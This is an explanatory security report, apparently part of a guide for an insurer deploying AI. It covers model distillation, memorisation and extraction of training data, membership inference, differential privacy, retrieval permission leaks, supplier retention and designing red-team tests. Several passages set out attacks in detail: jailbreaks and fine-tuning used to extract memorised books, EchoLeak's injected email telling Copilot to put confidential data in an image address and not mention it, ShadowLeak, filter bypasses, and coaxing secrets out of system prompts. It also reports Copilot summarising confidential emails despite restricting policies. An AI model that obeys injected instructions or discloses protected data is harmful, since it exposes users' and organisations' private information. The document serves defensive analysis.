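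At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, or less than one a minute. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports an earlier Anthropic count of 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Each account averaged about 26 requests a day, which an office worker could easily send. A rate limit low enough to stop such accounts would also stop most paying customers.

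Banning accounts one at a time doesn't help much. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool. Commercial resellers maintain these pools. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Uren describes intermediaries who forge identity documents and, when that fails, recruit real people in poor countries to pass the checks in person. Students, programmers and hobbyists also pay for access, so the market would survive without distillers. Resellers can also sell saved conversations as a by-product.

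API owners therefore have to look for groups of accounts. Anthropic caught DeepSeek partly through shared payment methods and identical timing across accounts. It also looks for the same narrow kind of prompt arriving thousands of times from different customers, and it asks suspicious accounts to verify their identity. These methods make a campaign harder to run, but they have not stopped distillation, since the September figures are much larger than February's. Part of the increase may come from better detection.

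### Quotas and answers for the garages

The insurer is in a better position than Anthropic because its API has only a few hundred customers, all with contracts and premises it can visit. It can set a quota for each business instead of each key, and count garages with the same owner or bank account as one business. A garage that handles 40 claims a month with ten photos each needs about 400 queries a month, so the insurer might allow 800.

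That quota alone would not prevent evasion. An attack typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries, so one dishonest garage could complete it in little more than a month, and five working together could do it in about a week. A limit of 20 photos per claim makes the attack easier to spot, because the garages would have to spread 1,000 near-copies of one picture over at least 50 claim numbers, and a duplicate check across claims could catch those. Honest garages will also exceed their quotas after a hailstorm, so the insurer needs someone who can raise the quotas within hours.

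The API should also return no more than the garage needs. It can report whether the photo is usable and whether an inspection is required, and send the fraud score only to the insurer's staff. Less detailed answers slow extraction and evasion, but they also disadvantage honest customers. Chauvin and colleagues used token probabilities to detect changes to models behind APIs, so a supplier that withholds them to protect its model also makes it harder for the insurer to notice drift.

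The NSA, CISA and FBI go further and recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could spoil a competitor's training data but would be a poor choice for the insurer. A garage suspected by mistake would get wrong advice about real repairs and have no way of knowing. Openly blocking suspected users and giving them a phone number for appeals does less harm.

Monitoring cannot detect copying that uses only ordinary traffic. If a competitor paid ten garages for the photos and verdicts from their normal work, it would collect 48,000 labelled examples in a year, nearly half as many as the insurer uses to retrain its own classifier. No garage would exceed its quota or send an unusual photo. The insurer can forbid such sales in its contracts, but it would probably learn of a breach only if a garage told it.

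## Leakage of training data

If the insurer's assistant has memorised parts of the 5,000 old emails used to fine-tune it, someone with ordinary access, such as a garage, might get it to write out a stranger's address or policy number. Deleting the emails from the insurer's servers would not prevent this, because the model's weights would still contain the information.

### Why models memorise

Training adjusts a language model to give a higher probability to each next token in its training text. General patterns are enough to predict most of a claimant's letter. For example, "I look forward to hearing" is nearly always followed by "from you". But no general pattern predicts a policy number, so training can make it more probable only by storing something specific about it in the weights. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) cites evidence that models are especially prone to memorise nouns, numbers and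 special characters. In such a letter, names and numbers also identify the writer.

Repetition strongly increases memorisation because each copy pushes the weights in the same direction. According to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), memorisation rises faster than the number of copies, and text with few copies is seldom memorised. A policy number in a single email is therefore less likely to leak than one quoted in a chain of twelve replies.

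Larger models memorise more of their training data. The survey reports that each tenfold increase in size adds a roughly constant amount of memorisation, and *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that larger models need fewer repetitions of a text to memorise it. However, *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that OLMo 3, an open model, memorised less than OLMo 2 at the same sizes.

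An unusual letter is hard to predict, which makes a model more likely to memorise it, but a letter that appears only once in the training data gives the model few chances to do so. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that large enough models were less likely to memorise structurally complex text at moderate levels of repetition, while small models showed the reverse. The insurer therefore can't assume that its most unusual letters are either the safest or the most exposed.

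### What the attacker starts with

Three attacks on training data need different starting points and reveal different things.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim extraction | Access to a model that produces text, and sometimes the opening words of a passage | Actual text from the training data |
| Membership inference | A complete record, and the model's loss or scores for it | Whether that record was in the training data |
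| Model inversion | A label or part of a record, and the model's scores | An estimate of the missing part, or of a typical input for that label |

A model can also reproduce training data verbatim by accident. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) reserves "extraction" for deliberate attempts and uses "regurgitation" for any near-exact copy a model produces, whatever the user intended. A claims handler could come across another claimant's address without anyone attacking the system.

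The insurer's photo classifier returns no text or pictures, so nobody can extract an exact copy of a photo from it, but membership inference could still show that a photo was in the training data. If the insurer had trained a model only on confirmed frauds, that would reveal whom it had accused.

Model inversion produces an estimate, which may be wrong. In 2015, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues produced recognisable faces from a face-recognition model using only a person's name and access to the model's confidence scores. An insurer might have a model that predicts the cost of a claim from the driver's age, car and medical history. Someone who knows the prediction, the age and the car can try each possible medical history and see which one fits.

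### Extraction from open models

The early studies are now history. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of exact training passages by querying a model, some of them rare and sensitive, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts. In 2023, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* extended the attack to ChatGPT. That December The New York Times sued OpenAI, with a 127-page exhibit of articles that GPT-4 had reproduced when given their opening sentences, according to Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*

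A model can reveal personal details from its training data with very little prompting. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes sending 5,000 blank email headers to GPT-J-6B, an older open model. The replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its training data, over three runs. The researchers had to check each address against that data, because a model asked to complete "please send an email to" almost always produces something that looks like an address, real or not.

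A model may also complete an ordinary sentence correctly without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and checked whether it continued each passage exactly. For comparison, they repeated the test on 5,000 passages from entries dated after training ended.

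| Length of the continuation | Exact matches, passages in the training data | False-positive rate, from later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the short matches could be ordinary prediction. A match of 50 tokens is much better evidence. The 0.04% comes from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

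Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. For the same model, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that counting near-matches raised the share of extractable Wikipedia sequences from 1.42% to 2.57%.

These averages conceal large differences between documents. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues studied 200 books and found that the amount memorised depended heavily on the book and the model. A few models had memorised entire books.

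An attacker cannot always realistically obtain text that a model has memorised. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 tries per passage. Some of the other passages were so unlikely to appear that nobody could expect to see them. Limiting queries therefore protects part of what a model has memorised.

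It gives no protection against someone who has the weights, because that person can directly calculate the probability the model assigns to any text. If they know a claimant's letter except for its six-digit policy number, they need to rank only a million candidates.

### Extraction from commercial models

Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models on thirteen books in August and September 2025. Each model was given the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 needed a jailbreak first. The study counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter book.

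| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and none recovered any text from a novel published after the models were trained. Famous books have many copies online, unlike a claimant's letter, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much personal data could be extracted from a model.

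Ahmed and colleagues reported the method to the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its own app, though there is no evidence that it withdrew the model because of the report. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

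Safeguards can also hide memorised text without removing it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then tested them on books left out of the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced at most 26 consecutive words from any of the 81 test books. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, including passages of more than 460 consecutive words. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had far less effect, which suggests that fine-tuning on the novels made text memorised in pretraining retrievable again.

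The study's headline figure, up to 85–90% of a book, needs some care because it combines 100 attempts at every excerpt and counts matches as short as five words. In the tests on other authors, runs of five to nine words made up about 77% of the matched text, and runs of 50 words or more made up only 5.6%. But some books were much worse affected. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

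An insurer that fine-tunes a supplier's model might make personal data recoverable again in the same way, so its tests before and after fine-tuning should also check for leakage.

OpenAI and Google told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that their models hold no copies of training data. In *VaultGemma* (2025), a report on one of its models, Google says that a model memorises attributes of its data and can sometimes generate the data from them. Whether a model contains a copy of a work matters in court, and Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to find that it does only if extracting the work is straightforward. Whether the weights held a copy makes no difference to a claimant whose address the model has shown to a stranger.

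### Membership inference

A model can have a low loss on an email because the email was in its training data or because the email is easy to predict. To distinguish these cases in a strong attack, the attacker trains many reference models on similar data, some with the email and some without it, and compares the target model's loss on the email with the losses of both groups.

Suppose the losses average 2.0 when the email is included and 2.6 when it is not, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the insurer's model has a loss of 2.1 on the email, that value is about 20 times as likely under the first distribution as under the second. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) uses this ratio as its score, and the attacker decides how high the score must be to call a record a member.

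Average accuracy is a poor measure of membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a record was in the training data. For example, one attack tested on 1,000 emails from the training data (members) and 1,000 others (non-members) might flag 505 members and 495 non-members, which is barely better than chance. Another might flag ten members and no non-members. Both are right 50.5% of the time, but only the second gives strong evidence that any particular email was in the training data. A better measure is the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack flags) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it flags), such as 0.1%.

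Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to test the membership inference attack LiRA on pretraining. They mainly report AUROC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. For models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, with 128 reference models and the typical single pass through the training data, AUROC ranged from 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, to 0.70. Few attackers could train that many reference models, and attacks that need less compute often do no better than guessing.

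Those results should not reassure the insurer about its own fine-tuning. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUROC for membership inference rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Developers often train on a small fine-tuning set several times. The team also found no correlation between a record's vulnerability to membership inference and its vulnerability to extraction, so the insurer has to test for both.

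Several earlier papers reported an AUROC of about 0.8 for membership inference attacks on large language models, but their benchmarks were flawed. The benchmarks took members (texts in the training data) from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it, so an attack could score well by recognising newer text, such as a mention of a recent event, without detecting membership. In tests where members and non-members come from the same period, the same kinds of attack often barely beat guessing.

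The objection also applies to the Wikipedia comparison with OLMo 2, which used later entries as non-members. If new topics are harder to predict, the true false-positive rate is higher than measured. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only to the extent that the two groups match.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, and so how much an attack can reveal about it. Let D be a dataset, D′ the same dataset without one record, M the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and S any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and every S,

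P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Any attack is a rule that looks at a model and answers "member" or "not a member". Let S be all the models for which it answers "member". If the record was in the data, the chance of that answer is P[M(D) ∈ S], the true-positive rate. If it was not, the chance is P[M(D′) ∈ S], the false-positive rate. Therefore

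true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, any attack, including one not yet invented, can identify at most about 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, the bound is 298%, so it gives no guarantee at that false-positive rate. A model with ε = 8 may still resist known attacks, but the insurer would have to test that.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing each training step:

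1. They calculate separately how each example would change the weights.
2. They shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size.
3. They add the changes together, with random noise.
4. They update the weights with the noisy total.

The noise hides the contribution of any one example but has less effect on a pattern shared by thousands, so large batches are important. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, on batches of about 518,000 sequences, five times the number of photos the insurer has.

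Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy at an ε of at most 2, which limits a membership-inference attack to a true-positive rate of about 0.74% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Google tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation. The table shows the resulting loss of accuracy.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, no differential privacy | GPT-2 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
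| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Part of the gap may have other causes, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe.

The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one document or person. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. Two copies double ε to 4, which raises the limit from 0.74% to about 5.5%. With seven copies, ε is 14 and the limit is useless at that rate. An insurer should make the claimant the unit of protection, since one person may have written a dozen emails.

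Training with differential privacy can also make a model state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and automatically checked each claim against the real ones. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of claims from VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, and 50.4% of claims from Gemma 3, which was not. They also fine-tuned GPT-J-6B on new articles about AI. The share of supported claims was 37.7% without differential privacy, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8, compared with 32.9% before fine-tuning. The automatic checker was an imperfect substitute for human judgement, but human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

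The likely reason is that the noise suppresses rare facts along with rare personal details. In a test with invented facts, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 passes and repeated some facts 60 times in each pass. At ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of them. An assistant trained this way would be unlikely to memorise a claimant's address, but it might also fail to learn an unusual policy exclusion and invent one instead.

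Differential privacy does not prevent all model inversion. If a model learns from thousands of drivers that a medical condition raises costs, someone can apply that pattern to a driver who was never in the data.

### Deduplication, filters and leaving data out

Removing duplicates from training data takes few resources and greatly reduces memorisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* reports that models trained on unfiltered text produced about ten times as much memorised text as models trained after exact and near-duplicates were removed. Near-duplicates account for most memorised content. For example, a claimant's letter may appear in full under every reply in an email chain, even though no two of the emails are identical. The insurer should strip out quoted text before comparing emails. It should also limit the number of training passes, since five passes repeat every email five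 times even after duplicates are removed.

An output filter blocks answers that match protected text. Gemini has one and sometimes returned an empty answer in both book studies, but Ahmed and colleagues could often get past the filter by changing their settings and requests. A filter that looks for exact matches misses an address with one word changed. A filter for claimants' details also needs a list of those details, which is another sensitive file to protect.

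The insurer can avoid that list by having ordinary code compare each answer with the open claim and the user's question. If an answer contains a policy number that appears in neither, the model either memorized the number in training or made it up, and the answer should not go out. This check works well for numbers and addresses, but not for a paraphrased account of someone's illness.

Leaving sensitive data out of training is the most reliable control, because a model cannot memorise what was never in its data. The insurer's assistant does not need real names or policy numbers to learn how handlers write, so staff can replace them with placeholders. They should do this in both the incoming emails and the replies. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines how models can memorise personal details that appear only in the inputs, even when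 the task is just to classify a record.

Redaction is never complete. If the 5,000 emails contain four identifying details each and a redaction tool catches 99% of them, 200 remain. Some messages identify their writers without a name, such as one about the mayor's car hitting the town Christmas tree. The insurer should drop such messages from the training set and plant test records in it to check what the model has memorised. Details the assistant needs for a particular claim can stay in the claim records for the policy look-up to fetch, although the assistant might then disclose them from the retrieved file.

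## Leakage of users' and organisations' data

Redacting the training emails keeps most claimants' details out of the model's weights, but the assistant still handles such details every day. It needs an address to draft a letter and a medical report to summarise an injury claim. Each request copies this material to several systems, some of which retain it.

### Where the insurer's data goes

Suppose a claims handler pastes in a claimant's letter and asks whether the policy covers the injury. The insurer's software searches the claim files for related passages and sends them to the supplier's API with the letter, the question and its standing instructions (the system prompt). If the model calls the policy look-up, the result goes to the supplier too. The insurer logs the exchange, and the supplier may keep its own copy.

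| Place | Who could see the data there | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The supplier and any reseller in between | Redaction before sending |
| Retrieved records | The person asking, even without a right to the record | The user's own permissions, enforced during the search |
| System prompt | Anyone who can question the assistant | Leaving secrets out |
| Tool calls | Whoever receives the email or web request | Limits on where the assistant can send data |
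| The insurer's logs | Engineers, support staff, anyone who finds badly protected storage | Restricted access, short retention |
| The supplier's storage | The supplier's staff and subcontractors, courts, intruders | Retention terms, redaction |
| A later model's training data | Possibly that model's users | Contract terms against reuse |

ETSI requires operators to tell end-users where and how they will use, access and store the users' data, including any use for retraining or review by employees. The insurer has to fill in a table like this one before it can write that notice accurately.

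### An assistant that can read more than its user

Developers often give an assistant a single login that can read every record, because this is simpler than handling each user's permissions. Suppose a trainee at an insurer may open 300 claims, while the assistant can read all 200,000. The trainee asks how the insurer usually settles whiplash claims. The search ranks passages by how closely they match the question, and the best match is a medical report on a colleague, which the model quotes. The claims system would have blocked the trainee from opening that report, but it allowed the request because it came from the assistant's login.

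The remedy is to search with the trainee's permissions, using ordinary code to narrow the search to the 300 permitted claims before ranking anything. If the code instead picks the ten best matches from all 200,000 claims and then removes the forbidden ones, it will often remove all ten. The trainee then gets no answer, and somebody will be tempted to loosen the filter.

The permissions also have to be current. A search index often holds its own copy of them, and if that copy updates only overnight, someone who loses access to a claim at nine in the morning can still question the assistant about it for the rest of the day. For medical files, the software should check the user's current permissions in the claims system before it passes a record to the model.

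Enforcing the user's permissions does not prevent leaks when those permissions are too broad. A folder of salary letters may have been open to all staff for years without anyone noticing, and an assistant can find it in seconds. The insurer should look for such folders before it connects the assistant.

A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, was a milder failure of this kind. Willing (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, reports that Copilot's chat summarised emails marked confidential, even where customers had data loss prevention policies (rules that restrict what software and people may do with sensitive content). Microsoft detected the problem on 21 January 2026 and deployed a fix in February. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes it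 to a code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Inboxes were unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably included the emails they answered.

Microsoft said users saw only what they were already authorised to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). If so, Copilot ignored a label but did not show one employee another's mail. That is less serious than the trainee's case, though the customers had specifically instructed Copilot not to read those emails.

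In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that users would see a consistent message whenever such a policy stops Copilot from using content. To test the policy, an insurer could ask Copilot every day to summarise a dummy email marked confidential. If Copilot returned a summary instead of the message, the insurer would know that the policy had stopped working.

The insurer also needs to keep each garage's documents separate from those of other garages. A separate index for each garage is safer than a shared one, because a query that fails to name an index returns an error. If the insurer kept all the documents in one index and filtered each search by garage, a single query that omitted the filter would search everyone's files. Maintaining a few hundred indexes takes more work, but this seems justified when the documents include details of other people's injuries.

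### EchoLeak, an email that could send files out

Even when permissions are correct, an attacker can get an assistant to send out data that its user is allowed to read. The attack requires three conditions, which Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. All three were present in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal data by sending one email.

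*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses an attack that exploited gaps in each of Copilot's defences. The attack began when an employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal files. Following instructions in the email, Copilot put confidential details into a web address in its answer. Loading an address such as attacker.com/policy-48213 sends the number to the attacker's server, even if the page doesn't exist.

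| Obstacle | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for injected instructions | The email read like a business request to its human recipient |
| A filter that removed outside links from answers | The link used a format that puts the address on a separate line, which the filter missed |
| The need for someone to click | The address was for an image, which the chat window loaded automatically |
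| A list of sites from which the window could load images | The request went through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which fetched the attacker's address |

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published details on 11 June. EchoLeak was a working demonstration, and Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

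Microsoft had already fixed a similar Copilot flaw in July 2024, after it was found that February. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the attack, in which the victim still had to click a link. The fix evidently did not remove the underlying combination. Amazon went further with its business assistant, Amazon Q, closing a leak of this kind by no longer displaying any links.

An organisation may not be able to see such a leak on its own network. ShadowLeak was a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. A hidden instruction in an email could make the agent open a web address that included data from the user's inbox. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and company might have had no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

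Reddy and Gujral recommend marking text from outside so that the model treats it as having no authority, but this works only if the model follows the marking. Restricting where data can go is more reliable. The insurer can show the assistant's answers as plain text, without images or clickable links, and block the assistant's network connections to everything except the systems it needs. Handlers would then have to find linked pages themselves, which is a minor inconvenience.

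A list of approved destinations does not prevent leaks if a service on the list will fetch unapproved addresses. EchoLeak relied on such a service. The user's own inbox can also be part of the route by which data leaves. Willison (2026) describes a way of getting files out of Microsoft Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval.

Viewing logs can leak data through a route that the application has blocked. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* reports that OpenAI's log viewer displayed model outputs unsafely, so data could escape even if the developer had used every available defence in the application. The contractor that screened the report closed it as "Not applicable". OpenAI confirmed the flaw after PromptArmor published it and said it was working on a fix. The insurer's own log viewer should also show outputs as plain text.

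### Open storage, trackers and shared links

Many leaks occur without anyone manipulating a model. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found a storage bucket (an online folder for files) belonging to 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. The bucket held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). It also held business documents, according to *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026).

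*Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the data as unprotected on the internet, which is an ordinary security mistake. Nobody has confirmed malicious access, but that is reassuring only if the storage kept a record of every download. Making storage private by default would prevent this mistake, and regular scans from outside the network would catch it. Both belong in any conventional baseline. AI makes the mistake more harmful because people put whole letters and medical histories into chats.

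Websites can also leak chats by design. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (May 2026) tested 42 chat services, 25 for general use and 17 for health, legal or educational questions. They gave each general service the same prompts, such as a request for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood, and recorded everything the browser sent out. Of the 42 services, 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies and nine sent users' exact prompts.

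The trackers reported the title of the page, as they do on a shop's website. A chat service titles each conversation with a summary of the user's question, which might be "Whiplash claim after drink-driving arrest". Of the 13 general services that leaked conversation content, 11 also gave trackers the user's email address, which lets a tracker connect the question to a person.

Bekos and colleagues used free accounts, accepted all cookies and left the privacy settings unchanged. Their results therefore apply to a handler using a public chatbot at home or at work, but provide little evidence about paid business services. An insurer that builds its own chat page should keep advertising and analytics scripts off it.

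Shared links can expose data when users misunderstand who can open them. A handler might press "share" to show a colleague a chat, and create a link that works for anyone who has it. If the link appears on a public page, a search engine may list the chat. The insurer can avoid this by turning off public links, or by making links expire and require a staff login.

Staff will still sometimes put company data into a public tool. *Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) advises organisations to verify what was exposed, preserve the evidence, contain the risk and check whether they have to notify anyone. A handler who panics and deletes the chat may destroy the only record of whose details were in it, so the insurer should make it easy for staff to report these mistakes.

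### What suppliers keep

Many suppliers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos tested such promises between July and November 2026. The company sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing decoys such as a web link or a working key to an empty Amazon cloud account. Each decoy appeared in only one request, so any use of it showed which request had leaked.

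KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that attackers were stealing prompts from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers copied requests as they arrived. If so, a setting that controls later storage could not have protected the requests.

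Separately, an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the links from about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or zero retention. One link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the link's first eight characters, so someone must have stored the rest. This is much stronger evidence of retention than an immediate visit, which could come from a system that reads links while answering.

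Data can leak partly because a prompt may pass through several companies. A gateway may send it to a marketplace, which sends it to the cheapest seller. McDaniel (2026) notes in *Dragos Canary Study* that privacy settings were binding only on the first company in the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. On 22 November, the gateway OpenRouter said it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints. Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has named the providers concerned, so customers cannot tell whether both companies are referring to the same three.

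An insurer should therefore treat a retention setting as a promise, and trust it only as much as it trusts the company making it. The contract should name every company that will receive prompts, forbid them from passing prompts to others, and ban training on the insurer's data. It should also cover the accounts that staff actually use because, as meshintelligence points out in *Who Reads Your Prompts*, terms on storage and training differ between providers and even between logins to the same product. A contract gives the insurer grounds to sue after a breach but does not prevent one, and the insurer may never learn that a supplier trained on its letters.

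Short retention periods limit how much data a thief can take from storage. If the insurer sends 1,000 letters a day, a supplier holds 365,000 letters if it keeps them for a year, but 30,000 if it keeps them for 30 days. Short retention does not protect against an attacker who copies requests as they arrive.

The retention period for the insurer's own logs is harder to shorten, because staff need the logs to investigate injections and fraud that may surface months later. ETSI's logging requirement sets no limit on how long operators keep them. One compromise is deleting the full conversations after 30 days but keeping the record of tool calls for a year, with a reference to each letter in the claim file instead of a copy of its text. An investigator would lose the assistant's exact wording but could still see which letter came before a suspicious change.

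Redaction protects data on every route because the sensitive parts never leave. The insurer's software can replace them with placeholders, as in the training emails, but keep a record of the originals on its own server and restore them in the reply. McDaniel similarly recommends blocking passwords and keys on the laptop, before any model receives them. McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells a tool for this, but Dragos's results support the advice. Redaction works less well for an injury claim, because the model can't summarise the medical details unless the supplier receives them.

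### Why a system prompt should hold no secrets

Developers sometimes put confidential material in the system prompt and tell the model never to reveal it. The insurer's system prompt might contain a database password, or the rule that claims under £1,000 need no inspection.

Access control is code that checks who is asking before it releases any data, and its result doesn't depend on how the request is worded. Telling a model to keep a secret doesn't provide this. If the secret is in the system prompt, the model already has it, and the only protection is the model's tendency to follow one instruction over another. A user can ask for a translation, a summary or the text spelled backwards, and a filter that searches answers for the secret would miss the reversed version. If the model reveals the secret once in a thousand independent attempts, a script that tries 2,000 times has an 86% chance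 of success.

The inspection rule can leak without the model quoting it. A garage that suspects the limit is between £500 and £1,500 can ask whether a £1,000 repair would need an inspection, then halve the range with each further question. If the assistant answers truthfully, the garage can find the limit to within about a pound in ten questions.

The insurer should therefore write every system prompt as if garages and claimants will read it. It should keep the database password in the server code that runs the look-up, where the model never receives it. The inspection rule should be in the claims software, which can return a decision on a real claim without answering hypothetical questions. Garages could still slowly work out the limit from their own claims, which is another reason to keep the random checks on small claims.

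The ETSI standard has no provision against putting secrets in system prompts, though it recommends that developers log changes to these prompts. An insurer that follows the standard has to add this rule itself. A leaked system prompt that contains no secrets does limited harm. It may help an attacker word an injection more convincingly, but it doesn't give them access to a database.

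## How to test whether the controls work

Anyone can check whether a system prompt holds secrets by reading it. Most other controls have to be tested by experiment, because nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will respond to a hostile email. ETSI's baseline standard requires tests before deployment and recommends independent testers with relevant skills, but it doesn't set out how to design the tests.

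### Turning a requirement into a testable claim

The insurer can turn ETSI's requirement that a system "withstand" adversarial attacks into a claim that a test could disprove by settling six points.

| Point | Question | The insurer's claim about its assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What needs protecting? | The inspection field in the claim records |
| Attacker | Who is trying? | A claimant with no help from inside |
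| Access | What can they send and see? | They send emails and see only the replies |
| Budget | How long can they keep trying? | 100 tries in each scenario, each adapted to earlier results |
| Measure | What counts as success? | The field changes without a handler's approval |
| Pass mark | How many successes are too many? | One or more in 300 scenarios |

A different answer to any of these questions can greatly change the result. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. Settings can also change the result. In one Anthropic test without safeguards, injections against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time with extended thinking and 17.8% without it. The insurer should therefore test the assistant with the tools and settings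 its handlers use.

The insurer should write down the pass mark before the test. Otherwise, a team that has seen four successful attacks can usually find a reason why four is acceptable. Repeating a failed test without fixing anything is also misleading. A system with a true attack success rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of completing 150 trials with no successful attack, but a team that allows itself five runs has a 22% chance of at least one such result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends registering the sampling method and decision criteria in advance for this reason.

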